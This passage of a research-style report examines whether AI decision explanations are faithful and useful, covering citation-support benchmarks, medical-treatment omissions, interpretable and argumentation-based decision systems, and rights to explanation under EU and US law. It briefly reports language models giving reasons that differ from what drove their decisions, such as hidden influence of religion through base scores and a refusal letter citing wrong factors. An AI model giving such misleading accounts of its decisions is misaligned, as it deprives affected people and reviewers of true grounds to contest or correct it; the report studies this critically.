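| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

The stronger models almost never invented a quote. When they failed, it was usually because they quoted too little. For instance, they might support a claim about a drug and the age range it is recommended for with a passage that only recommends the drug. The last column shows that the missing support was usually in the sections the model had read. So the low score for Claude Opus 5 mostly reflects how much work it leaves to the reader, and does not mean that 63 per cent of its claims were false.

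When questions are harder, more citations fail to support the claim at all. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave models unsolved questions in biomedical research and found that nearly all their citations were to real papers. Of DeepSeek-V4's 3,342 real citations, 41.2 per cent fully supported the claim, 45.8 per cent supported part of it, and 13.1 per cent did not support it at all. GLM-5.1 did much worse, with 56.7 per cent of its 97 real citations going to the wrong paper. The judges were language models that read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support in the body of a paper.

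### Every claim supported, and the wrong treatment

Take an invented patient whose surgeon has removed a breast tumour. A model reads her record and recommends a year of trastuzumab, with four claims to justify it:

- Her tumour was HER2-positive (source: the pathology report).
- It had spread to two lymph nodes (source: the pathology report).
- Trastuzumab is a standard treatment for HER2-positive breast cancer that has reached the lymph nodes (source: the guideline).
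- Treatment normally lasts one year (source: the guideline).

All four sources support the claims they are cited for. But the record also contains a recent heart scan showing severe heart failure. Suppose also that another chapter of the guideline advises against giving trastuzumab, which can weaken the heart, to patients in her condition. The recommendation would then be wrong because it leaves out this contraindication.

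An atomic fact-checker could easily pass this answer because it checks only the facts the answer contains, and the answer doesn't mention the heart scan. The search for evidence can also miss the omission, because a claim about the length of treatment retrieves passages similar to that claim, which may not include the chapter on heart failure.

Now suppose her heart is healthy but she also has advanced pancreatic cancer and will probably live only a few months. The guideline is meant for patients whom doctors hope to protect from a relapse years later. She would have the infusions and their side effects but probably wouldn't live long enough to benefit. The guideline may not mention patients like her, in which case even a perfect search of it would not find this objection. Someone has to notice that the guideline was written for people in a different situation.

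*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate medical AI, cites large studies in which doctors followed guidelines only about 55 to 60 per cent of the time. Some departures come from outdated training or lack of knowledge. But the paper also cites a study in which doctors followed guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives, which suggests that some departures are attempts to fit the treatment to the person. About 86 per cent of the clinical grading criteria that the paper analysed came directly from a guideline or similar document. A test built on such criteria would tend to reward the trastuzumab recommendation for the patient with pancreatic cancer.

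Results from AI Overviews suggest that omission is common. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria that physicians wrote for each question. The overviews scored 54.2 per cent for accuracy but only 21.6 per cent for completeness, which covers key steps, caveats and warning signs. Agnoli and colleagues also found no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported its statements and how accurate it was. Both measures are automated and noisy, which makes a relationship harder to detect, but the result gives no reason to treat good citations as a sign of a correct answer.

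### The reply that checking facts is still worth doing

Supporters can answer that many errors are invented or garbled facts, which source checking is designed to catch. Vladika and colleagues report that their checker often found and corrected wrong drug doses and answers that confused one procedure with another. Supporters can argue that checking a dose is useful even if a citation doesn't prove the whole recommendation. ecancer's *Retrieval augmented AI may improve accuracy and trust in oncology applications* describes a review in which systems that retrieved trusted documents were more accurate than standard models across multiple studies.

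Citing sources also gives the reviewer something to verify. A doctor can do little except agree or disagree with a bare claim that a patient's history favours a treatment, but can open the scan and the guideline page if the model cites them. This only helps if people check the sources, and Agnoli and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely do so with AI Overviews. Exact quotes make checking easier, which is why Zhang and colleagues wanted each quote to be sufficient by itself.

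The reply is strong for errors in what the answer contains, but omissions need a separate check that starts from the patient, such as one based on a list of everything the decision depends on. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials, each of which has a list of entry criteria. Clinicians rated whether the claims in its rationales could be traced to the patient's chart and whether the rationales addressed the criteria that mattered. VERDICT scored higher than two other systems on both, in samples of 16 patient-trial pairs for each comparison. A similar list would have caught the omitted heart failure if it had included heart function.

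Another approach is to search the record for important content that the model left out. *CARE* (2026) tested this on medical summaries in 75 reviews by three clinicians, all of whom co-wrote the paper. The reviews covered 79.0 per cent of the omitted content with the system's flags and 50.4 per cent without them. The share of omissions that the clinicians found themselves rose by only 9.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

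## The view that the decision procedure itself should be readable

A doctor who checks every citation still cannot see how the model weighed the cited facts. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that nobody should accept this when the stakes are high. She defined a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. She wanted organisations to use interpretable models instead, which people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score.

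Rudin mainly criticizes explanations that imitate a black box with a simpler model, as LIME does. She argues that if the simpler model matched the black box in every case, people could use it and discard the black box, so a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a refused applicant cannot tell which group their case falls into.

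An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about which features the model uses. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a simple model to the scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race because the simple model did. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so race could help the simple model predict the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

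COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that three rules, which an algorithm learned from data on Broward County, Florida, are about as accurate. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A readable rule can still be unfair. The first rule predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but his lawyer can see that and object to it.

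Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues defended added explanations partly on the grounds that readable models are often less accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth for structured data, such as tables with meaningful columns like income or prior offences. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the results helped her team much more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed faults in the data. She accepts that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build. For some high-stakes decisions, she suggests banning black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least making vendors report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

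The refused loan involves a credit score, an income and some debts, so by Rudin's argument the lender doesn't need a language model to make the decision. A doctor's note is harder because it can't be interpreted with a short list of rules. Researchers who want to keep the decision readable therefore use a language model to read the text and an open procedure to make the decision.

### Reading with a model, deciding with code

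Dividing the work between a language model and code is simplest when the procedure already exists. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested this division on six calculators that doctors use in emergency care. One is the HEART score for chest pain, where 0 to 3 points means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate and 7 or more high. The language model marks each input as present, absent or unknown, and copies the supporting words from the clinical note. Code throws out any finding whose quote is not in the note, then calculates the lowest and highest scores still possible.

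Suppose the note supports 2 points and does not mention troponin, which is worth up to 2 more. The final score could be from 2 to 4, which spans low and moderate risk, so the system prompts the doctor for the troponin result. If the note supports 0 points, the patient is at low risk whatever the result, so the system does not prompt the doctor.

On 1,200 synthetic cases with a simulated clinician, this system chose the right category 99.4 per cent of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the reader. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, scored 99.6 per cent doing the whole task itself. When the simulated clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or none, the divided system scored 87.0 per cent, compared with 83.5 per cent for Opus. When the notes were messy, it scored 98.6 per cent, compared with 99.8 per cent for Opus. Vera Zúñiga does not claim that dividing the work makes a capable model more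 accurate.

The clearer benefit is that anyone can see how the code treats missing information. When Vera Zúñiga changed it to treat undocumented findings as normal, the system put 8.5 per cent of patients in too low a risk category. A language model working alone can make the same assumption without its output showing this. Missing information is common, since only 52 per cent of 584 real case reports contained enough to determine the category.

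Some systems put fixed code around a decision that stays opaque. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a diabetes screening tool that uses code to retrieve records and compare numbers, but a fine-tuned language model still produces the risk score. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (Dou and Cao, 2026) starts from an XGBoost model that scores payments for fraud. Fixed tools find the ten most similar past payments whose scores differ from the new payment's by at least 0.2, and compare their SHAP values. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then writes the explanation, citing the evidence for each claim by ID, and a rule-based validator checks the result.

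The choice of comparison payments can change the explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol, working without the tools, compared one payment that scored 0.93 with other high-scoring payments and named the amount as the main factor. The controlled workflow compared the same payment with ones whose scores averaged 0.38. The amount had raised those scores too, so the workflow attributed the difference to the customer's average spending over the past day and week.

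All 900 controlled runs passed validation, and none of the 900 unguided runs linked its claims to evidence IDs. But Dou and Cao gave the procedure only to the controlled runs, so this mainly shows that the model follows a procedure when given one. They also state that the validator checks whether the diagnosis is consistent with the evidence, not whether it is right for the business. The data were simulated, and no fraud analysts took part. By Rudin's argument, the explanation is more orderly, but the model it explains is still a black box.

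### How arguments become a decision

Most decisions have no published points score. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) instead use a formula to weigh arguments written by a language model, in systems they call ArgLLMs. The arguments form an argumentation framework, in which links show which arguments support or attack which others. The language model also gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1 for its strength taken alone. The formula then calculates the strength of the main claim from these scores and links.

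Freedman and colleagues use a formula called DF-QuAD in their main experiments, and also tried an alternative called quadratic energy. DF-QuAD has two steps:

1. Combine the supporters into one strength, s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, and the attackers into another, a, in the same way. A single argument keeps its own strength, and no arguments give 0.
2. Start from the claim's base score, b. If s is larger than a, the final strength is b + (1 − b)(s − a). If a is larger, it is b − b(a − s). If they are equal, it stays at b.

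For example, the claim that a lender should approve a loan might start with a neutral base score of 0.5. The supporting argument, that the applicant has held a steady job for five years, scores 0.8. The attacking argument, that the applicant's debts are high for their income, scores 0.6. The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.5, the system approves the loan. If the attacking argument scored 0.9, the final strength would be 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.45, and the system would refuse the loan.

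Arguments can have supporters and attackers of their own. Suppose the loan officer responds to the attacker scored 0.9 by adding that the applicant repaid much of the debt last month, and scores this new argument at 0.5. The attacker's strength falls to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, the claim's strength rises to 0.675, and the system approves the loan. Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument in favour can never lower the claim's final strength, and raising the score of an argument against can never increase it. An instruction typed to a chatbot carries no such guarantee. However, the guarantee also covers mistaken corrections, so it does not ensure that the system's decision is correct.

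### What ArgLLMs gain and lose in accuracy

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on true-or-false claims adapted from three question sets, covering common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medical exams. Each set had 500 claims, half of them true. The comparisons were asking the model directly, asking for its confidence in the claim, and asking it to reason step by step. The ArgLLMs started either from a neutral 0.5 or from the model's own score for the claim. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with one supporter and one attacker per claim:

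| Model and claims | Direct | Confidence | Step by step | ArgLLM, neutral start | ArgLLM, model's own start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 78 | 79 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini, reasoning | 77 | 74 | 75 | 66 | 74 |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 74 | 71 | 72 | 62 | 71 |
| GPT-4o, medical | 85 | 82 | 85 | 74 | 83 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs do not compromise accuracy. This is roughly true in the last column, but not in the one before it, where the decision depends only on the arguments. There, GPT-4o lost 11 points on medical claims.

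The last column is very close to the confidence column. Across all 22 combinations of model and question set, the two differed by at most four points, and by about 0.3 on average. The arguments may therefore contribute little, and the most accurate version may get much of its accuracy from the model's initial score for the claim, which no argument explains. If that score is 0.9, the attacking argument must outscore the supporting one by more than 0.44 to bring the claim below 0.5.

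### ArgEval and corrections that apply to every case

ArgLLMs answer only yes-or-no questions and write new arguments for every case, so a correction to one case does not carry over to the next. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) introduces ArgEval to remove both limits and applies it to choosing treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

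Before ArgEval is used on any patient, a language model reads four clinical guidelines and lists the treatments. It then writes arguments for and against each treatment, with base scores and the conditions under which each argument applies. For example, one argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves a critical part of the brain or if the patient scores below 50 on a scale of daily functioning. For each patient, the model's only task is to extract the relevant facts. Code then removes the arguments that do not apply, and DF-QuAD computes a strength for each treatment.

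The test used 360 synthetic patients and nine treatments, and an oncologist helped write the rules that defined the right answers. Two language models on their own, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, matched those answers 88 and 86 per cent of the time, respectively. An adapted form of ArgLLMs scored between 82 and 87 per cent. Eight versions of ArgEval, each run with both models, scored between 44 and 88 per cent. The scoring was lenient for all of them, since any score between 0.25 and 0.75 counted as right for two of the three labels.

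ArgEval's best result therefore equals that of the plain models, and it takes less computation to run because the model writes the arguments only once. But a hospital would have to choose a version before knowing which works best. The settings that scored 88 per cent with Qwen3-30B scored only 70 per cent with gpt-oss-20b.

Dejl and colleagues then used a single patient's case to correct a version that had scored 80 per cent. It had recommended too strong a course of radiotherapy, so they adjusted the base scores for that treatment until the treatment's strength fell just below 0.5. It had also recommended surgery for a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, because it had not recognised that the guidelines' warnings about surgery applied there. They fixed this by clarifying the descriptions of two facts that the model extracts. These changes raised the score for the whole set to 88 per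 cent.

This is an advantage over correcting one answer at a time, but a bad correction would spread just as widely as a good one. The test was also favourable, because the 360 patients were combinations of a few characteristics and a third of them had tumours in the thalamus. The researchers made the corrections themselves.

### VERDICT and decisions by logic

VERDICT, the clinical-trial matcher that can catch omissions by working through a list of criteria, has no argument scores. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* sets four requirements for it:

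- Grounding: the stated reasons must be the ones that produced the decision.
- Faithfulness: the system must list whatever it assumed because the record was silent.
- Consistency: it must apply the same policy whenever the same facts recur.
- Actionability: it must name the smallest changes that would reverse the decision.

The labels can confuse, because what the paper calls grounding is what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness.

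For example, a clinical trial might require stage IV cancer and adequate kidney function, and a patient might have stage III cancer and no kidney test. A language model turns the criteria into logical conditions and marks each fact about the patient as observed in the record, filled in by a stated policy, or unresolved. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, then finds the patient ineligible. A second calculation finds the smallest change that would reverse this result, which is a change in cancer stage. If the same patient had stage IV cancer, the solver would return "eligible" and list adequate kidney function as an assumption. A language model writes up the result but cannot change it.

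VERDICT was more accurate than four ways of prompting the same language models to decide. On 552 patient-trial pairs, its F1 was 0.900 with GPT-4.1 and 0.754 with GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.884 and 0.691 for the best prompting method. A panel of GPT-5 judges supplied most of the labels for these pairs. On 363 other pairs, whose eligibility labels came from people, VERDICT led the best prompting method by 0.04 to 0.10. Another system that used a solver did much worse, so the improvement did not come from the solver alone.

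Plain models were also poor at following rules for missing information. Even when given the right rule for each criterion, they reached the required decision only 71 to 81 per cent of the time. In another test, the researchers edited patients' records to remove the reasons a plain model had given for a rejection. The models then changed their decision in only 27 to 65 per cent of cases. A clinician judged about 80 per cent of the edits valid, so faulty edits explain some of the unchanged decisions.

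VERDICT's decision always changes when its pivotal conditions change, but this guarantee applies only to the encoded record. If the language model misreads a lab result, the solver draws a valid conclusion from a false fact.

### Faithful to the calculation

Freedman and colleagues compare their frameworks to Rudin's interpretable models, and Dejl and colleagues describe ArgEval's explanations as faithful by construction. This is correct for the calculation, because anyone with the arguments and scores can redo the arithmetic and get the same decision. Doing so is impossible with a self-explanation.

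The comparison with Rudin's models is weaker because the three rules for predicting arrest cover every step from a person's age and record to the prediction, while in an ArgLLM the step from the loan file to "debts are high, 0.6" happens inside the language model. Suppose it scores that argument at 0.6 for one applicant and 0.9 for another with identical finances but a different religion. The first gets the loan and the second does not. Both explanations are faithful to the calculation, but neither mentions religion. Religion has affected the decision through the base score, a hidden influence like the one Arcuschin and colleagues found in ordinary reasoning.

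It is also unclear what a base score measures. Freedman and colleagues call it "quite subjective" and expect people to score the same argument very differently. Dejl and colleagues corrected the radiotherapy scores by adjusting them until the system gave the right recommendation. This is a sensible way to tune a system, but it means that the scores partly reflect the desired answer.

DF-QuAD also treats every argument as separate evidence. If the model writes the 0.6 argument about debt twice in different words, the combined attack becomes 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, the claim's strength falls from 0.6 to 0.48, and the system refuses the loan. ArgLLMs allow only one attacker per argument, but ArgEval allows any number, so ArgEval needs some check for repetition.

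A missing argument is even more harmful. If the model omits the heart failure of the patient considered for trastuzumab, nothing in the formula counts against treatment. Dejl and colleagues tried to prevent such gaps with critical questions, including whether the patient has any contraindications. With gpt-oss-20b and a neutral start, the questions raised accuracy from 69 to 80 per cent in the simpler version of ArgEval but lowered it from 85 to 70 per cent in the deeper one.

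### Errors that a person can find

Supporters can accept all this and reply that someone can now at least correct the errors. A doctor cannot edit a language model's parameters, but can strike out an argument, lower a score or fix a misread test result, then rerun the calculation.

VERDICT provides the best evidence for this reply. Running on GPT-5 mini, it disagreed with the official labels in 59 cases, and its developers traced the cause of each. In 31 of them, VERDICT had filled in missing information differently from the people who wrote the labels. Another 14 came from labels based on a looser standard of eligibility, and only 10 came from misreading the criteria. A hospital that disliked how VERDICT treats missing information could change the policy, and the change would apply to every patient.

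However, this reply depends on someone checking for errors. The VERDICT paper warns that a formal derivation may seem authoritative even when it has a subtle extraction error. Freedman and colleagues and Dejl and colleagues both leave user studies to future work, so nobody has shown that a busy doctor would notice that a score of 0.9 should be 0.5. Readable rules also do not guarantee useful advice, as the refusal letter that named only one of two grounds shows.

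Evaluative AI, proposed by the researcher Tim Miller, requires more of the user. The system gives evidence for and against each option, and the user makes the decision. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues explain in *An approach to Evaluative AI through Large Language Models* that Miller worried people who can only accept or reject a recommendation may accept it blindly. In the paper's example, the system lists data engineer, data scientist and software engineer as possible matches for a job advert, and shows which words count for and against each.

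Ermellino and colleagues get this evidence by running several attribution methods on a classifier, measuring how far the methods agree, and having a language model discuss the results with the user. The user then makes the decision, but the evidence comes from explanations of a black box, which Rudin wanted to avoid. ArgEval could provide more readable evidence by showing a doctor the arguments for each treatment without applying a threshold. The doctor would still need to notice any argument the model had left out.

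## The view that people affected are owed an explanation

The approaches so far mostly serve the person who makes or reviews a decision, while a fourth view is concerned with the person affected by it. According to this view, a lender owes a refused applicant reasons even if its system is very accurate, because the applicant cannot challenge the refusal, or plan around it, without knowing the grounds.

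Washington, D.C. adopted a model called IMPACT to score its teachers and used the scores in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, who taught maths there, asked how anyone could justify using a measure they could not explain to evaluate people, an objection that would apply even if IMPACT had identified the weakest teachers perfectly.

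### The argument from self-advocacy

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, bases her argument on the Bax example and others like it. She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, and says it must meet three conditions. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

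She has in mind people's interest in informed self-advocacy, which combines the abilities to have a say in the rules that govern them, to plan ahead to meet those rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. These abilities matter most in institutions that have power over people and that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and many lenders and employers.

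People have this interest even when decisions are usually accurate. If a lender is right in 99 of every 100 refusals, the applicant it wrongly refused still needs a way to show that it made a mistake, and the other 99 need to know how to qualify next time.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer a possible objection, that people need evidence of unfair treatment more than they need explanations. Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint because of that score, but most people would not know why a "red" score mattered to the employer, or whether it was a good reason to reject someone.

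She therefore argues for two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it. For the refused loan, it might be that the lender requires an income of $30,000 because people who earn less have more trouble repaying a loan of this size. A causal explanation describes what generally brings about the outcome the rule is meant to select for, for example that borrowers who clear their other debts first are more likely to repay. Neither describes the computation behind a particular refusal. Her proposal differs in this from that of Wachter and colleagues, whose counterfactuals link one model's inputs to its outputs.

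An Australian case shows how a general explanation can expose individual errors. The government used an algorithm to find people whose income had been too high for the benefits they received. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 a fortnight throughout, and could receive a debt notice for benefits they were entitled to. After campaigners publicised the method, people with seasonal work could see and correct the mistake without a detailed account of their own case.

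Vredenburgh also considers the cost of providing explanations. An explanation must be true and intelligible to be useful, but the more exact it is, the fewer people can follow it, and tailoring one to every reader would be very expensive. She proposes a high-level description of the rules, along with experts who would interpret it for free. These experts would work somewhat like welfare caseworkers, and because they would see many cases, they could notice patterns that no single applicant can.

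This solution is harder to apply to a language model, because the model may not follow the written policy a lender gives it. The Australian algorithm followed the rule that campaigners publicised. In the earlier example of an applicant refused because of their postcode, the lender could accurately state its income rule and a good reason for it, but the applicant would not learn that the postcode had mattered. Vredenburgh accepts that the rules may be only approximately true of a complex system, and she suggests using a simpler model to describe an opaque one. Rudin's objection applies here, since the applicant can't tell whether the simpler model is wrong about their case.

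Arcuschin and colleagues detected the effect of religion by comparing matched applications. The free experts might eventually spot the pattern too, but they see only the people who come to them for help, and no two of those people are identical.

When the stakes are high and a decision imposes harm or withholds something people are entitled to, Vredenburgh's right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to meet the rules. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from arguments about fair procedure. It recommends avoiding uses of AI that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs. It would allow opaque systems in supporting roles, even for high-risk decisions, if the decision itself can still be explained. A loan officer who used a model to find documents in the file might meet that condition,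 but one who signed whatever the model recommended would not.

### Whether there is a general right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases no such right exists. They consider the right superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way to achieve its purpose, depending on which version its supporters mean. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in social and scientific policy. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

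The misread payslip is one of those cases. A statistical audit could miss it, but the applicant would recognise the wrong income immediately. We would need empirical research to know how rare such cases are. A lender could also catch this error by showing applicants the data it used, without explaining the decision. Karlan and Kugelberg have this sort of alternative in mind when they call explanations a poor means to the end.

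Cordasco and Véliz (2026), writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to an explanation. They argue that an explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is true and can be independently checked. But in some decisions, nobody can write down the criteria in advance and the decision-maker has to discover them. Requiring verifiable explanations in those cases, they argue, makes the decisions less accurate. They still think fuller explanations are sometimes owed, on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

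Their objection is weaker for a loan with fixed eligibility rules, because the lender has already written down the criteria. It is stronger when a tumour board weighs an unusual case or a lender predicts repayment from a long business plan. Even then, the size of the trade-off is disputed, since Rudin found little or none with structured data.

### What the EU Court of Justice required

European law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In one case, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked how the company had reached that result, its explanation was easy to understand but contradicted the decision. It said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal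 weighting", and the score it sent her showed very good credit standing.

CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in 2019, but the city authority enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already told her enough. A Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court what the company had to disclose. An expert appointed by that Vienna court had proposed a long list, including the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the result.

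In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company had to make the explanation concise and intelligible, however complex the system, because the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it. Providing the algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise or easy to follow.

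The Court added that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the lender gets this counterfactual explanation by re-running the model, it is better evidence than a self-explanation, but it can still leave out an important factor. Suppose a model requires an income of $45,000 from applicants in one postcode and $30,000 from everyone else. An applicant from that postcode who earns $35,000 could receive a letter saying that $45,000 would have been enough. This would be true, but it would hide that the same person would have got the loan at another address.

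The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation has to be true as well as clear. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must also be able to verify the explanation herself. Under the ruling, she can access her data to check that they are correct, but she has no comparable way to check the explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk, and the Court ruled that Austria could not impose such a blanket exclusion.

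The right is also limited to decisions "based solely on automated processing". In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the same court held in 2023 that a score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A language model's recommendation could plausibly count in the same way if the employees who sign off loans nearly always follow it. If they decide for themselves, the right may not apply.

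### What other rules require

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86. The right covers most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, and applies when a decision that relies on one has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A benefits office could arguably comply by saying that a model had assessed the claim, that an official had reviewed it, and that the claim failed because of undeclared income. Article 86 does not expressly require the office to show that the undeclared income caused the model's assessment.

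Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, concludes that the article therefore does not cover credit scoring, which falls under Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive. Member states must apply their national versions of the directive from 20 November 2026. Consumers will then be able to get a "clear and comprehensible" explanation of the creditworthiness assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. They will also be able to give their view and ask the lender to review the decision. These rights apply whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Unlike the GDPR right, they therefore cover loans where an employee makes the real decision with a model's help.

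The meaning of "logic" is less clear here. Górski lists readings that range from a bare statement that the lender used AI to a full mathematical description of how the model handled the file. He expects courts to look to the GDPR, which uses similar wording. If they do, the requirement to explain what the lender actually applied could extend to consumer credit.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Lenders can't just say that the applicant failed their internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. A refusal letter like phi-2's, which cited the wrong factors, would therefore seem to break the rule however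 well it was written. But under the same commentary, lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A letter that gives only "income" as a reason can be accurate without telling the applicant how much more they need to earn.

US medical-device law instead uses explanations to help decide which software to regulate. Some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device, and one of the conditions is that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software that fails this condition and require evidence that it is safe and effective. A developer whose software is open to review may therefore not have to provide that evidence. The condition protects patients only if clinicians do review the basis, and it gives patients no right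 to see it.

All of these rules call for reasons or a basis for review, but they differ in what else they require:

| Rule | Who can see the reasons | Must they be understandable? | Must they be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person subject to the decision | Yes, in plain and concise language | Yes, they must describe what was "actually applied" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Yes, "clear and meaningful" | Not stated |
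| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The consumer | Yes, "clear and comprehensible" | Not stated, though courts may follow the GDPR |
| Regulation B | The refused applicant | They must be specific | Yes, they must describe the factors actually considered |
| US medical-device exclusion | The health professional | The professional must be able to review the basis | Not stated |

None of these rules requires a check on whether the decision was correct, though other duties come closer. The GDPR lets people check and correct their data, and Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances. Either could reveal the misread payslip. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but this applies to the system as a whole, which can be accurate and still be wrong about one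 person. The most direct check on a single decision is the right to contest it or have it reviewed, and the value of that right depends on whether people can use the explanation they receive.

### The charge of regulatory fiction

A legal duty to give true reasons is only useful if someone can produce them. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) worked out what several areas of European law require of explanation methods, including data protection, company directors' duties to their firms, and product safety and liability. They found that each area requires different properties and that existing methods fully meet none of these requirements. The biggest gaps were in correctness (which this report calls faithfulness) and in estimates of how confident one can be in an explanation.

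*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) takes the same approach to the AI Act. A legal expert on the research team sorted the Act's explanation duties by who receives the explanation and what it covers. The researchers then marked faithfulness, robustness and complexity as mandatory, desirable or unspecified for each duty, and ranked explanation methods by how well they might comply. The ranking can help a lender choose a method, but that method can still give a false explanation of why the lender refused a particular applicant.

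Górski argues more broadly that technical explanations often create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with transparency rules but the consumer learns nothing useful. In studies he cites, some of them his own, lawyers saw passages in which LIME, SHAP or a similar method had highlighted the words that most influenced a classifier's output. The lawyers were unsure what to make of the highlighting because they were used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument. Surveys suggest that banks use explanations mainly to help developers improve their models. Before the ruling in CK's case, an Amsterdam appeal court had accepted that a company need disclose only the general weights its system gives to each factor, which may explain little about why it refused a particular person.

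Górski wants companies to give a justification instead. He points out that people expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a report of which neurons fired or how the judge's mind wandered while deciding the case. A lender would likewise set out the applicant's circumstances, the rules and contract terms that apply, and why they lead to a refusal.

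An applicant can contest a justification like this more easily than a list of weights, by disputing a fact or the reading of a rule. Language models are suited to writing such justifications because they argue fluently, but that fluency is also a reason for caution. When the grounds are a matter of judgement, a model can find an acceptable justification for either answer, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the debt-to-income ratio in the paired loan applications.

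Górski's comparison with the courts suggests a partial safeguard. Polish judges often rely on expert witnesses, but they cannot justify a judgment merely by citing the expert's conclusion. Requiring a loan officer to justify each refusal from the file before seeing the model's reasons might expose some of the refusals that the file does not support.

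## The view that tested performance should carry the weight

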